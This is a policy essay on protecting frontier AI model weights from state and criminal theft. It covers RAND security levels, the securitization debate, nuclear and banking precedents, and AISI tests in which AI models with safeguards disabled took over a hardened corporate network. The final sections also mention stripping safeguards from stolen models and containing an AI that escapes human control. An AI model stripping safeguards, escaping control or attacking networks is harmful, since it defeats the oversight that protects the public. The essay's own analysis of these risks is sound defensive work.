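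Anthropic expects protecting its models from theft to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. It thinks AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders are maturing. And as labs check their customers more carefully and get better at preventing distillation, other ways of obtaining a model's abilities become harder, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

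### What a lab can't do alone

The defences differ in whose cooperation they need.

| Who has to act | Defences |
|---|---|
| The lab alone | Deleting spare copies, cutting access, two-person approval, hardened interfaces, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, hiring outside testers |
| The lab with its suppliers | Confidential computing, tamper-resistant chips, verified parts and software, secure data centres |
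| The lab with the state | Government-grade background checks, secret intelligence about attackers, protection against armed force |

The measures in the first row take a lab most of the way to SL3, and a company can adopt all of them now if its managers accept the inconvenience. The two leading labs may still fall short, which suggests that the first obstacle is priorities. This fits Neuberger's complaint. Changing those priorities requires no new technology or emergency powers.

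The defences in the second row take longer to put in place. Chip designers need years to add a security feature, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab has to get involved while the design can still be changed. This also limits what a government could achieve by declaring an emergency. It could order a lab to disconnect its network overnight, but a missing chip feature would still take at least a few years to add, so steady preparation does more for these defences than urgency.

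Sources disagree about how much belongs in the third row. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that only the government has the powers and capabilities that SL5 requires, and mentions disconnected facilities at secure locations. That seems too strong, because a company can build a shielded room and unplug a network, and in the Task Force's design the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the result. Thiergart and colleagues more cautiously call their staff grades the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and leave open whether private vetting is good enough. RAND said that reaching SL5 would "likely" require help from the national security community.

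The research agenda's better argument is that a lab acting in its own interest will stop adding protection too early. Each additional layer costs the lab much more than the one before, but most of the benefit goes to the public, which would suffer much of the harm from a stolen model. Economists make the same argument about pollution, and the remedies are just as ordinary. The agenda suggests that the state share the cost, guarantee purchases or provide shared facilities. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes government research on confidential computing, a small trial of secure ways to run models, and voluntary help from the National Security Agency in detecting attacks. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a single national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

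State help has a drawback: an agency that helps guard a lab learns where the lab's weak points are. One of RAND's 38 routes is access that a company's own leaders have approved, often secretly, and its example is an FBI wiretapping tool. RAND also warns that labs will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A lab that invites an agency in therefore needs rules about what the agency may do with what it learns.

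### The price in research speed

SL5 would slow down research, but nobody knows by how much. No lab has operated at that level, and RAND's experts gave very different estimates of what the strictest measures would cost. It is easier to say which work would suffer.

The heaviest burden falls on people who need the weights themselves. Researchers often work by typing a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying something else. Thiergart and colleagues would ban this inside the weight enclaves, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs. This would affect researchers who study the inner workings of models, partly to make them safer. Repairs would also slow down, because RAND would forbid engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a working product.

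Other research would suffer less, because Thiergart and colleagues allow quick experiments with unreviewed code in the outer network, as long as the code runs in a confined environment. The lab they have in mind, where AI models do much of the research, could keep trying out ideas quickly even though it handled its best models slowly. Its human researchers would still have to work in protected rooms, without internet access or phones.

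Training could be the most expensive problem. Labs would like to train a single model across several data centres, which then have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft standard, they would have to move anything above the limit on physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. They suggest exchanging updates daily by courier, but describe this workaround as speculative. They have asked for evidence that encrypted long-distance connections could be safe enough to relax the rule.

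A lab that accepted all this on its own would fall behind competitors that stayed at SL3. The Task Force's plan avoids part of the problem by letting labs prepare now and put off the practices that slow work the most until they decide a model needs them. Labs would still have to pay for the buildings and chips in advance, without knowing whether they will ever adopt those practices.

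## How the argument for lab security becomes an emergency claim

If labs won't pay for such protection, the government could step in, on the ground that the country might not recover from the theft of a sufficiently powerful model. Three texts from 2024 and 2025 develop this argument in detail. Many of the protections they recommend come from RAND or resemble its advice, but the texts add a reason for urgency that could justify much more than guarding files.

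### Three calls to secure the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Lock Down the Labs* as a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive by about 2027, and superintelligence, AI far beyond people, soon afterwards. He wanted labs to protect both their weights and their algorithmic secrets. The weights of 2024's models didn't worry him much, but he feared that China would steal a later model that could do AI research by itself and use it to catch up at once. Protecting algorithmic secrets seemed more urgent to him because labs were already making the discoveries that later models would depend on, and thousands of people knew the most important ones.

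Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year studying what it would take for the United States to build superintelligence in a national project and keep it out of Chinese hands. For their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they interviewed more than 100 specialists and inspected a data centre with former special forces operators. One operator described an attack costing less than $20,000 that would destroy a key part of the facility, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. The Harrises concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

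The political scientist Arnold (2025) proposed three tiers of AI regulation in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article in the defence magazine *War on the Rocks*. The government would leave low-risk models alone. For intermediate-risk models, it would require safety tests and enforce secrecy about the weights. For high-risk models, it would audit the data centres, vet the staff, and treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

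| | Aschenbrenner | Harris and Harris | Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Former lab researcher | Analysts with many government and lab contacts | Political scientist who has written about the harms of secrecy |
| Referent object | The "free world" and America's lead | A lasting American advantage, and American freedoms | America's strategic position |
| Threat | Chinese theft of secrets and weights | Chinese theft and sabotage | China getting to advanced AI first, with or without theft |
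| Deadline | 12 to 24 months | Work on a secure data centre may have to start within months | Secure sites take years, while models advance in months |
| Likely audience | Security officials and people in AI | Congress and the security agencies | The White House and defence-minded lawmakers |
| Measures | Disconnected data centres, security clearances, constant monitoring, and more or less a government project | Excellent lab security in any case, and offensive operations for a national project | Clearances, audits and state secrecy for the riskiest models |

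Each column has the parts of a securitizing move, but the requests differ greatly. Arnold compares labs to nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories, then asks Congress to pass a bill and the White House to set up a task force. That is mostly normal politics with alarming language, although the state secrecy in the proposal could put labs beyond public scrutiny. Arnold also says openly that a national security framing may win over lawmakers who would otherwise resist regulation. Harris and Harris go much further and want the United States to slow China's progress and extend its own lead "by any means necessary".

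The three texts agree on so much partly because they draw on one another. Harris and Harris build on Aschenbrenner, and Arnold takes most of the technical evidence from Harris and Harris. Arnold also repeats a description of the labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", which comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes at length. Andreessen went on to say that China was downloading all American AI research every night, which he called "my own assumption". The interviews are new evidence, but most of the interviewees are anonymous.

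### Why someone might want an emergency

The serious argument behind the rhetoric begins with the claim that states can get past the labs' present defences. Security reviews reportedly put the two leading labs at or just below SL3, the level for withstanding criminals and industrial spies. Aschenbrenner notes that states and other hackers, without an AI race to motivate them, have got into a nuclear weapons programme that had no outside connections and taken 22 million security-clearance files from the American government. At Google, which he thinks has the best security of any lab, an engineer got AI code out by pasting it into a notes app and saving it as PDF files.

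Strong protection also takes years. Harris and Harris cite the small controllers that monitor servers and keep running when the server is off. An attacker who takes one over has privileged access to the machine. A single Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of these controllers, and finding another supplier would be slow. Replacing data centres would also be slow, and teams studying whether existing ones could meet the highest security standard had concluded, at least provisionally, that they couldn't.

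A stolen model could be decisive in a conflict between states, or help somebody kill many people. Aschenbrenner most fears that China could steal a model that can automate AI research, eliminating the American lead. Both countries would then rush to superintelligence, with no time to make it safe. He also worries that terrorists could strip the safeguards from a stolen model.

Finally, the argument holds that the labs will not do enough in time. A measure that slows research by 10 percent could hurt a lab that adopts it alone, even if the country would gain from every lab adopting it. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together made it possible to reach and copy some of the company's most valuable secrets. He said managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

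If all this is right, a government that waits for a theft as proof of the danger will act too late, because nobody can take back a copied file and the missing protection would take years to build. Critics of securitization need to answer this argument as well as object to the language around it.

### Better locks or emergency powers

All four claims are good reasons for better protection. Whether they also support emergency powers depends on what one adds to them.

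Foreign intelligence services are skilled enough that labs need stronger security and probably some government help. But Aschenbrenner concedes that private firms could probably stop what he calls "regular" economic espionage. He notes that trading firms protect secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thinks a government project becomes necessary only when China makes theft its top priority, and his evidence is an estimate by one unnamed expert. RAND's 32 experts disagreed about the same question, and some thought much more modest measures would keep everyone out. The post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that a lab's level of security matters even if the lab can't withstand the very best attackers.

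The long lead times are a reason to start early, as Aschenbrenner himself argues when he warns that a sudden crackdown later would slow research far more than gradual improvement now. That supports passing a law this year, but it supports emergency powers only if legislatures are too slow. Harris and Harris expect this of Congress, which they think would pay for a national project only after "warning shots" so alarming that it would be too late to build one securely. They may be right, but lawmakers who won't approve money without a disaster are unlikely to approve emergency powers without one either. The argument therefore works only if the executive acts without Congress, which is the case that worries securitization theorists.

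The claim about stakes combines two dangers. One is that a stolen model could help somebody commit mass murder, so the lab should keep everyone out, almost regardless of who they are. The other is that the model could give its owner a decisive military advantage, which makes the thief's identity much more important. Aschenbrenner makes both arguments. He says that even without national competition, labs should protect their weights from terrorists and rogue states, and should be able to contain an AI system that escapes human control. His case for guarding the weights in those passages would still be strong without any mention of China.

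The case for guarding algorithmic secrets would weaken more. A terrorist group with a better training method would still need an enormous number of chips to use it, so the secrets mainly need protecting from rival companies and states. People also carry these secrets in their heads, and Aschenbrenner would protect them by vetting, separating and intensively monitoring everyone who knows them. The argument for these measures, which intrude on employees more than any others, therefore relies most heavily on rivalry.

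Aschenbrenner calls the labs' reluctance to tighten security a tragedy of the commons. The standard remedy for that is a rule that binds everyone, such as a fishing quota, which governments can set without emergency powers.

His best historical example also gives only limited support to emergency powers. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard begged Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, a possible material for controlling a nuclear reaction. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then measured graphite wrongly and had no published figure to check his result against, so the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed it. If he is right, secrecy made an enormous difference. But Fermi kept this secret because his colleagues persuaded him to, before the United States was at war.

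### From guarding a data centre to attacking one

Harris and Harris say that every plan to protect a national superintelligence project must include offensive operations. Suppose the United States builds a data centre from which nobody can steal anything. China could still destroy it, perhaps cheaply. The Americans would then have to stop work and fall behind, or move to a less secure site where China could steal the weights. In a race, protecting the weights therefore also means protecting the building. No building is indestructible, so they conclude that the project must also act against its adversaries from the first day.

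According to a footnote, this holds only in a race. If the two countries merely want to prevent each other from building superintelligence, an attack on a data centre causes a delay, and the owner can keep a copy of the weights somewhere safe. The case for offensive operations therefore depends on a prior decision to race.

Even in a race, Harris and Harris's conclusion seems too quick. They say that a few hundred thousand dollars would fix the weakness behind the $20,000 attack, which is very little for a facility worth $2 billion. A second secure data centre would be far more expensive, but it would remove the dilemma about where to move the work. They would presumably reply that a defender can't foresee every attack. That is true, but offensive operations can't prevent every attack either. Harris and Harris accept that such operations risk escalation, but they answer that the present course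 carries that risk anyway.

They do want limits on the people in charge of a national project, including independent approval for major decisions, protection for whistleblowers, and the ability to halt the work. But they have redacted much of their discussion of how to slow China down. The last of the five questions is whether outsiders can contest a measure, and they can't contest the redacted parts of this plan.

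The same reasoning can support measures that have little to do with theft. The Institute for Progress (2025), an American think tank, suggested using emergency and national security exemptions from environmental law to get data centres built faster. It also wanted some of the government's help to come with stricter security requirements, so a lab could get relief from environmental rules by accepting security rules.

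Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race is already lowering standards. They say AI companies and some safety organisations use the race with China and speculative existential risks to push AI into military systems that haven't met established safety requirements. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. During the Cold War, Starr proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and let society decide which to accept.

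Aschenbrenner can fairly say that he wants higher standards, since he would give up speed for security. Starr's limit applied to power stations, and the United States was never as open about its bomb designs. Still, the example shows that a country in an arms race can discuss how much safety is enough.

### Counting the language of threat

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the grammars of threat and risk in 25 speech acts from the United States, taken from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. They classified Aschenbrenner's essay, one of the 25, as national, threat-based securitization.

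Their clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked. Each figure is a share of all the codings in its document.

| Code | Commission report, 2019 | Executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
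| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission also referred to China 696 times. These differences are large, but a commission on national security will naturally write about armies, and an order to government departments will naturally be about rules. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background briefings for lawmakers, scored much higher on militarization, at 43.7 percent. Few people would call a background briefing a bid for emergency powers, so the code seems to measure what a document is about at least as much as what its authors want.

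The two documents also come from different administrations. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that threat language may have been more typical of the first Trump administration and risk language of Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive. They chose documents by subject and by the standing of their authors. That suits a study of influential speech, but it means the percentages can't show how common either grammar is in American debate. The study does show that official bodies in one country can describe the same technology in both ways.

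Their point about motives is more useful for labs. A measure with a narrow national purpose may make people safer everywhere. If the government makes labs protect their weights purely to keep them from China, terrorists and criminals will also find the weights harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this to the United States' decision to end its biological weapons programme, which was meant to keep such weapons from spreading to adversaries and lowered the risk of biological attack for the whole world. The comparison works well for lab security, but sabotaging a Chinese data centre would not benefit bystanders in this way.

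Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, made a wider comparison of official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They moved a 15-word window through the texts and linked terms that appeared together in a window more often than chance would predict. This showed which term had the most links and which were most closely associated with "safety".

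| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links, and the share of other terms it links to | "Risk", 0.388 | "High risk", 0.367 | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security, 0.286 |
| Term most closely associated with "safety" (0 is chance, 1 is always together) | "Robustness", 0.383 | "Health", 0.517 | "Stability", 0.242 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable.

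No foreign enemy appears among the leading terms in any of the three networks. This fits the idea that officials mostly discuss AI in terms of risk, but one would expect the same result from a collection with so many regulatory texts. Some of the numbers rest on very little text. "Robustness" occurs in only 15 of the American windows, and because the windows overlap, a single mention can account for all 15. Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI. By the Copenhagen School's standard, they would have to show this, because certifying a product or assessing a risk doesn't break any rules.

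### Humanity as the thing to protect

Some people want labs to be secure for everyone's sake, whichever country the labs are in. Securitization on this scale is called macrosecuritization, a term Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* for security claims above the level of states. They also recalled that the Copenhagen School had paid more attention to states and similar groups because such groups can easily present each other as threats, whereas people who speak for the whole world have trouble finding an audience.

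The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation, abstracted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, on why emergency claims on behalf of humanity so often fail. He studied attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. No world authority can declare an emergency for humanity, so the great powers decide whether to protect humanity or protect themselves from one another. The claims fail when leaders fear the other country more than the shared danger. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, how much influence domestic securitizing actors had over the state, and what leaders believed about the threat.

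On this theory, an argument for lab security that starts from protecting humanity may well turn into one about protecting the nation. This seems to happen in Aschenbrenner's chapter. He wants time to make superintelligence safe, which would benefit everyone, but he expects to get that time from an American lead over China. A 2024 reply, *Against Aschenbrenner*, draws on Sears to argue that the essay helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. That is possible but hard to test, since states were spying on technology companies long before the essay appeared.

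National motives don't always displace shared ones. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons for their own reasons and only later negotiated the convention banning them. They also warn that rivalry over AI could make international agreements harder to reach.

People can warn of a threat to humanity without calling for emergency measures. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, has warned of catastrophic risks to humanity but asked only for research and international governance. Making humanity the referent object also doesn't prevent abuse. In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked whether a policy of protecting humanity would safeguard it or globalise power. Their question is fair because a government that claims to be saving everyone could use that claim to justify almost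 anything, including surveillance far beyond its borders.

### Who has accepted the claim

American officials and their advisers took up the idea of a race faster than the idea of securing the labs. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI faster. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* asked for "moonshot" programmes on the same model, so that the United States would win the competition with China. Both proposals were mainly about building AGI, but Aschenbrenner, like Harris and Harris, had argued that building it faster without better security would help China.

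Congress was harder to convince. Harris and Harris spoke to dozens of congressional offices to find out which policies lawmakers would accept, and how far that range would have to move. Their prediction about warning shots suggests that it would have to move a long way. They also quote a former defence official who believed that legislators would push for much tighter controls if they knew how badly foreign spies had compromised the labs. The official may be right, but was guessing how legislators would react to evidence they hadn't heard.

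The executive branch accepted part of the claim. In July 2025, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. According to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan covers cybersecurity and national security assessments, supports open-source AI, and applies mainly to the government itself. A government that thought the theft of model weights would endanger the nation would probably be more cautious about encouraging companies to publish theirs. Arnold wrote the *War on the Rocks* article partly because the plan's light regulation seemed inadequate. By the Copenhagen School's standard, the move was unsuccessful at that point, because the government had accepted the rivalry but not the extraordinary security measures.

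Others rejected the premise. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes AGI as "the argument to end all arguments", because companies keep saying that it is weeks or months away and use this to attract investors. Companies do have this commercial motive, and there is a real risk that people will stop questioning a technology that seems inevitable. But the forecasts had some basis. Insiders told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that AI already wrote up to half of their lab's code and would write 75 percent by the end of the year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

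Aschenbrenner's own deadline is harder to assess. In June 2024 he predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that has now passed. A successful theft may leave no trace, so the lack of a public scandal doesn't refute him. Harris and Harris assume that China already has all the labs' algorithmic secrets. A deadline is a poor basis for deciding when an emergency begins or ends if it can pass without anyone knowing whether the disaster happened.

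The labs' own researchers are also an audience, because they would have to work under the new rules. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) suggests one reason they might resist. People who use a technology every day think about it in concrete terms, while warnings about a foreign threat are usually abstract. Max applies this to Europeans whom American officials want to stop relying on Chinese AI hardware, but it could also apply to researchers who lose a quick way of running experiments because of a threat of spying they have never seen firsthand. Harris and Harris found that most labs had a deep aversion to anything more than token security. They also suspected that many of the best researchers would accept remote sites and close surveillance for the chance to work on superintelligence.

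## Planning for state hackers without naming an enemy

A lab's security team may not need to know who the thief is, although Aschenbrenner and the Harrises built their case around one, China. NATO's specialists could help Estonia in 2007 even though nobody could prove who was attacking it. A defender mainly needs to know what an attacker can do, and can make most practical decisions by considering four attributes.

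| What the attacker has | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Skill | Whether prompt software updates are enough, or the lab must assume that attackers know flaws the vendor doesn't |
| Budget | How large a bribe an employee might get, and so how many people should have to approve a transfer of weights |
| Access | Whether the lab can trust a supplier's equipment without checking it |
| Persistence | How long to keep records of network activity, since 90 days of records are little help against an intruder who arrived a year ago |

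All four answers stay the same whether the thief works for China, Russia, or a criminal gang with the same means.

Punishing a thief, unlike defending against one, requires knowing who it was. A prosecutor has to charge somebody, sanctions need a target, and a government that retaliates against the wrong country makes a new enemy without deterring the thief. Intent can matter too. Under American economic espionage law, for example, it matters whether the thief meant to help a foreign government. Evidence about identity and intent may take months to gather, or never turn up, but a lab can encrypt its weights without waiting for it.

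### The attacker in the nuclear rules

American nuclear regulation is the closest precedent for planning this way. Since 1979, the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, have included a "design basis threat", a general description of the attackers that a licensed facility must be able to withstand "with high assurance".

The rule, 10 CFR 73.1, has one version for sabotage and another for the theft of nuclear material that could be used in a bomb. The theft version is the closer comparison for a rule about model weights. According to the current text in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, the attackers are well trained, perhaps by an army, and willing to kill or be killed. They may carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, arrive by land or water, and come through several entrances at once. An insider may open doors for them or just pass them information.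 The text also lists vehicle bombs and "a cyber attack", but it doesn't specify the attackers' country or cause.

The NRC kept to this approach after the September 2001 attacks. While it was revising the rule, several people asked why an organisation like al-Qaeda didn't count as an enemy of the state, which would have made defending against it the government's responsibility. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) says that the rule does not focus on "the identity, sponsorship, or nationality of the adversaries". The rule defines a range of attacks that a plant must be ready for, whoever carries them out.

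The revision began in April 2003, when the NRC, after consulting other agencies and the industry, ordered plants to add guards and patrols, stop vehicles further away, and screen employees more thoroughly. It later decided to turn the general features of these orders into a regulation. Congress gave it 12 factors to consider, including suicide attacks and help from several insiders, and the public sent in 919 comments. The new rule took effect in April 2007. Nothing suggests that the commission broke any law in 2003, but the rulemaking gave far more people a say. The Congressional Research Service, in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, calls the strictness of these requirements a significant issue in Congress, especially since 2001. A danger that people took very seriously was thus still a matter of normal politics.

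The public could see only part of what it was debating. Some commenters wanted nuclear plants to withstand at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC disagreed but didn't publish its own number. It keeps such details in restricted documents, which are based largely on intelligence. Critics called this secret rulemaking, because the commission could change the details without telling anyone. The NRC replied that the restricted documents were only guidance, and that people had been able to comment on numbers and weapons without reading them.

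The critics had a point, because a duty to withstand "multiple groups" means little until someone specifies how large a group is. But New Jersey, Illinois and the industry's association were among the few outsiders who saw the drafts, after obtaining clearance. Judged by the five questions, the rule does well on describing a capability and on ordinary law, and moderately well on whether outsiders can contest it.

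### Bombers from Cuba

A regulator also has to decide where the operator's duty ends. This question reached a court over two reactors that Florida Power & Light wanted to build at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who argued his own case, objected that Cuba might bomb them. He was more worried about the years from 1970 to 2011, when the company expected to run the reactors, than about 1967.

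The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, refused to consider the objection and turned its refusal into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). Under the rule, an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to include protection specifically against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

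The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) records the commission's three reasons. A civilian company can't predict how an enemy will attack, let alone design a reactor to survive every modern weapon. The country has traditionally left defense against enemy attack to the military, so that all citizens share the burden. Much of the relevant information is secret, and the rest is better kept out of public hearings.

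The court upheld the rule, accepting that the burden Siegel wanted to impose would stifle civilian nuclear power. It said Congress expected a company to show that its plant was safe from the company's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not from whatever a foreign enemy might be able to use against it in 1984. The exclusion still appears, with the same wording, in Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, according to CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts*, a 2026 copy of the regulations.

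Section 50.13 depends on who the attacker is, while the design basis threat depends on what the attacker can do. The nuclear industry wanted to merge the two by treating every attack beyond the design basis threat as a job for national defence, but the NRC said they were not equivalent. The NRC sets the design basis threat at the strongest attacker that a private security force can reasonably be expected to stop, and it can raise that level if private forces improve. The law reserves the most powerful weapons for soldiers and police, so the design basis threat excludes attackers whom only those weapons could stop. Some commenters suspected that "reasonably" meant "cheaply". The NRC denied this and noted that it may not legally consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate.

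Other commenters asked for a clear boundary between the company's responsibility and the government's. The NRC thought a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable. If a stronger force attacks, the guards are supposed to keep fighting, though less effectively, while police and federal agencies come to help. The commission also opposed putting government forces in charge of everyday security, because two classes of employees would then be responsible for reactor safety in an attack, which could make the reactor less safe. The same objection would apply if an intelligence agency took over the security of a lab's computers while the lab's engineers kept running them.

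### Where the line would fall for a lab

A copy of 50.13 would be a bad rule for AI labs, because it could excuse them from defending against the thieves that people worry about most. The reasons behind it don't transfer well either. A power company can't shoot down bombers, but a lab can delete a spare copy of its weights, which makes theft harder for states and criminals alike. A country can leave bombers to its air force because air raids are rare in peacetime and hard to miss. State hackers routinely work in peacetime, come in through the company's own internet connection, and may go unnoticed for years, with no military force in between to stop them. The point about secrecy does transfer, since a lab shouldn't have to describe its weak spots at a public hearing, but it is a better argument for closed hearings than for freeing labs from any duty to defend themselves.

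Even the nuclear precedent may leave companies responsible for preventing theft. Section 50.13 covers "attacks and destructive acts", and a spy who copies a file destroys nothing. The D.C. Circuit also listed among Congress's concerns keeping privately held nuclear materials "secure against loss or diversion". The court wasn't deciding a case about foreign thieves, so this is only an inference. But it fits the design basis threat, which treats theft as something the operator has to prevent.

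A better test for labs is what a private force can reasonably be expected to stop. On RAND's scale, that would clearly include the criminals and industrial spies of SL3, and it could include the standard state operations of SL4 once suppliers provide the necessary hardware. At SL5, the lab would need help from the state. Labs also face legal limits similar to those on nuclear guards. They can't tap a suspect's phone or break into a foreign server to delete a stolen copy.

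Anthropic has already drawn a line of this sort for itself by putting state attackers with novel chains of zero-days out of scope, and it deserves credit for saying so. But it is much less clear who is supposed to deal with those attackers, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission could at least name the armed forces as responsible for the attackers it left out.

Asking what a defender can reasonably do raises another problem, because an attacker that no company can stop is still dangerous. If a regulator published only the threat that labs must withstand, readers might think nothing worse existed. It would be more honest to describe the attackers beyond that level too, and to name the agency responsible for dealing with them. The regulator would also have to write far more about hacking than the NRC did, since the public nuclear rule covers the whole subject in the words "a cyber attack".

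### Paying people to attack a bank

Bank supervisors in Britain and the European Union have skilled testers attack banks to find out whether their defences work, because a description of an attacker doesn't show this.

The Bank of England launched the British scheme, CBEST. Andrew Gracie of the Bank said at the launch that it would bring together threat intelligence "from government and elsewhere" and tailor it to each firm's business, according to ITPro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*. Testers use this intelligence to simulate a realistic attack on the firm's live systems. The Bank runs CBEST with two other financial regulators as part of ordinary supervision.

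American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that the regulators still found gaps in banks' basic defences, especially in installing software updates and controlling who can log in. An intelligence service has little need for secret techniques against a bank that is behind on its updates. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which combines findings from recent tests, says that the scheme gives strong assurance and that the publication itself adds no new regulatory expectations.

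The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018, and ECB staff have since aligned it with EU law. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (ECB, 2025) describes tests that use realistic, intelligence-led attacks on live production systems. Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has provided for such tests at financial firms that the authorities select (ECB guide for banks, 2025). These firms must be tested at least every three years, although the ECB can change the frequency (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The active part of the test lasts at least 12 weeks, which gives the testers time to work as patiently as a state would.

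A test scenario may well imitate a known group, but the duty to undergo the test doesn't depend on which group it is, and nobody has to declare an emergency. This is probably the best existing model for checking labs against capable attackers, though the way results are published would need to change. British regulators can publish combined results without embarrassing any one bank because there are many banks, but there are so few frontier labs that readers could easily guess which of them had failed.

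Testing also shows whether anyone notices an intruder. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on tests of two organisations by CISA, the American cyber security agency. At both, the testers gained control of the whole Windows domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts. One organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the other detected nothing. A limit on outgoing data would do little for a lab that, like the second organisation, didn't notice the intruders.

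### An enemy list in disguise?

A sceptic could say that this neutrality is a pretence. Only a few governments can mount an SL5 operation, so any reader of a rule that describes such an attacker can fill in the names. Leaving the names out might even make things worse, since nobody can dispute an unstated accusation.

This objection confuses capability with hostility. A list of the most capable states would include the United States, which a British or French list of enemies would leave out. A lab in London or Paris that could withstand all of the most capable states could therefore withstand the Americans too. But a sceptic can reply, probably correctly, that American officials writing rules for American labs would have only a couple of rivals in mind.

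A better answer is that the list may not stay short. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, as an AI lab does. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find.

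AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took control of the Windows systems in a company's research section in every completed run of the test. The models started on a separate machine, without a login to the company's network, and got no instructions beyond that objective. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

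| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

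The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details, and that the software updates dated from before September 2026. However, AISI thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

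A real lab with competent security staff on duty overnight might have stopped these attacks. Even so, $168 is a far lower barrier than a state's budget. Breaking into a well-defended network through original research used to require a team of rare specialists, but now the barrier is access to a model without its safeguards. A thief who stole such a model's weights could remove the safeguards and use it against another lab, so a single theft could create another capable attacker.

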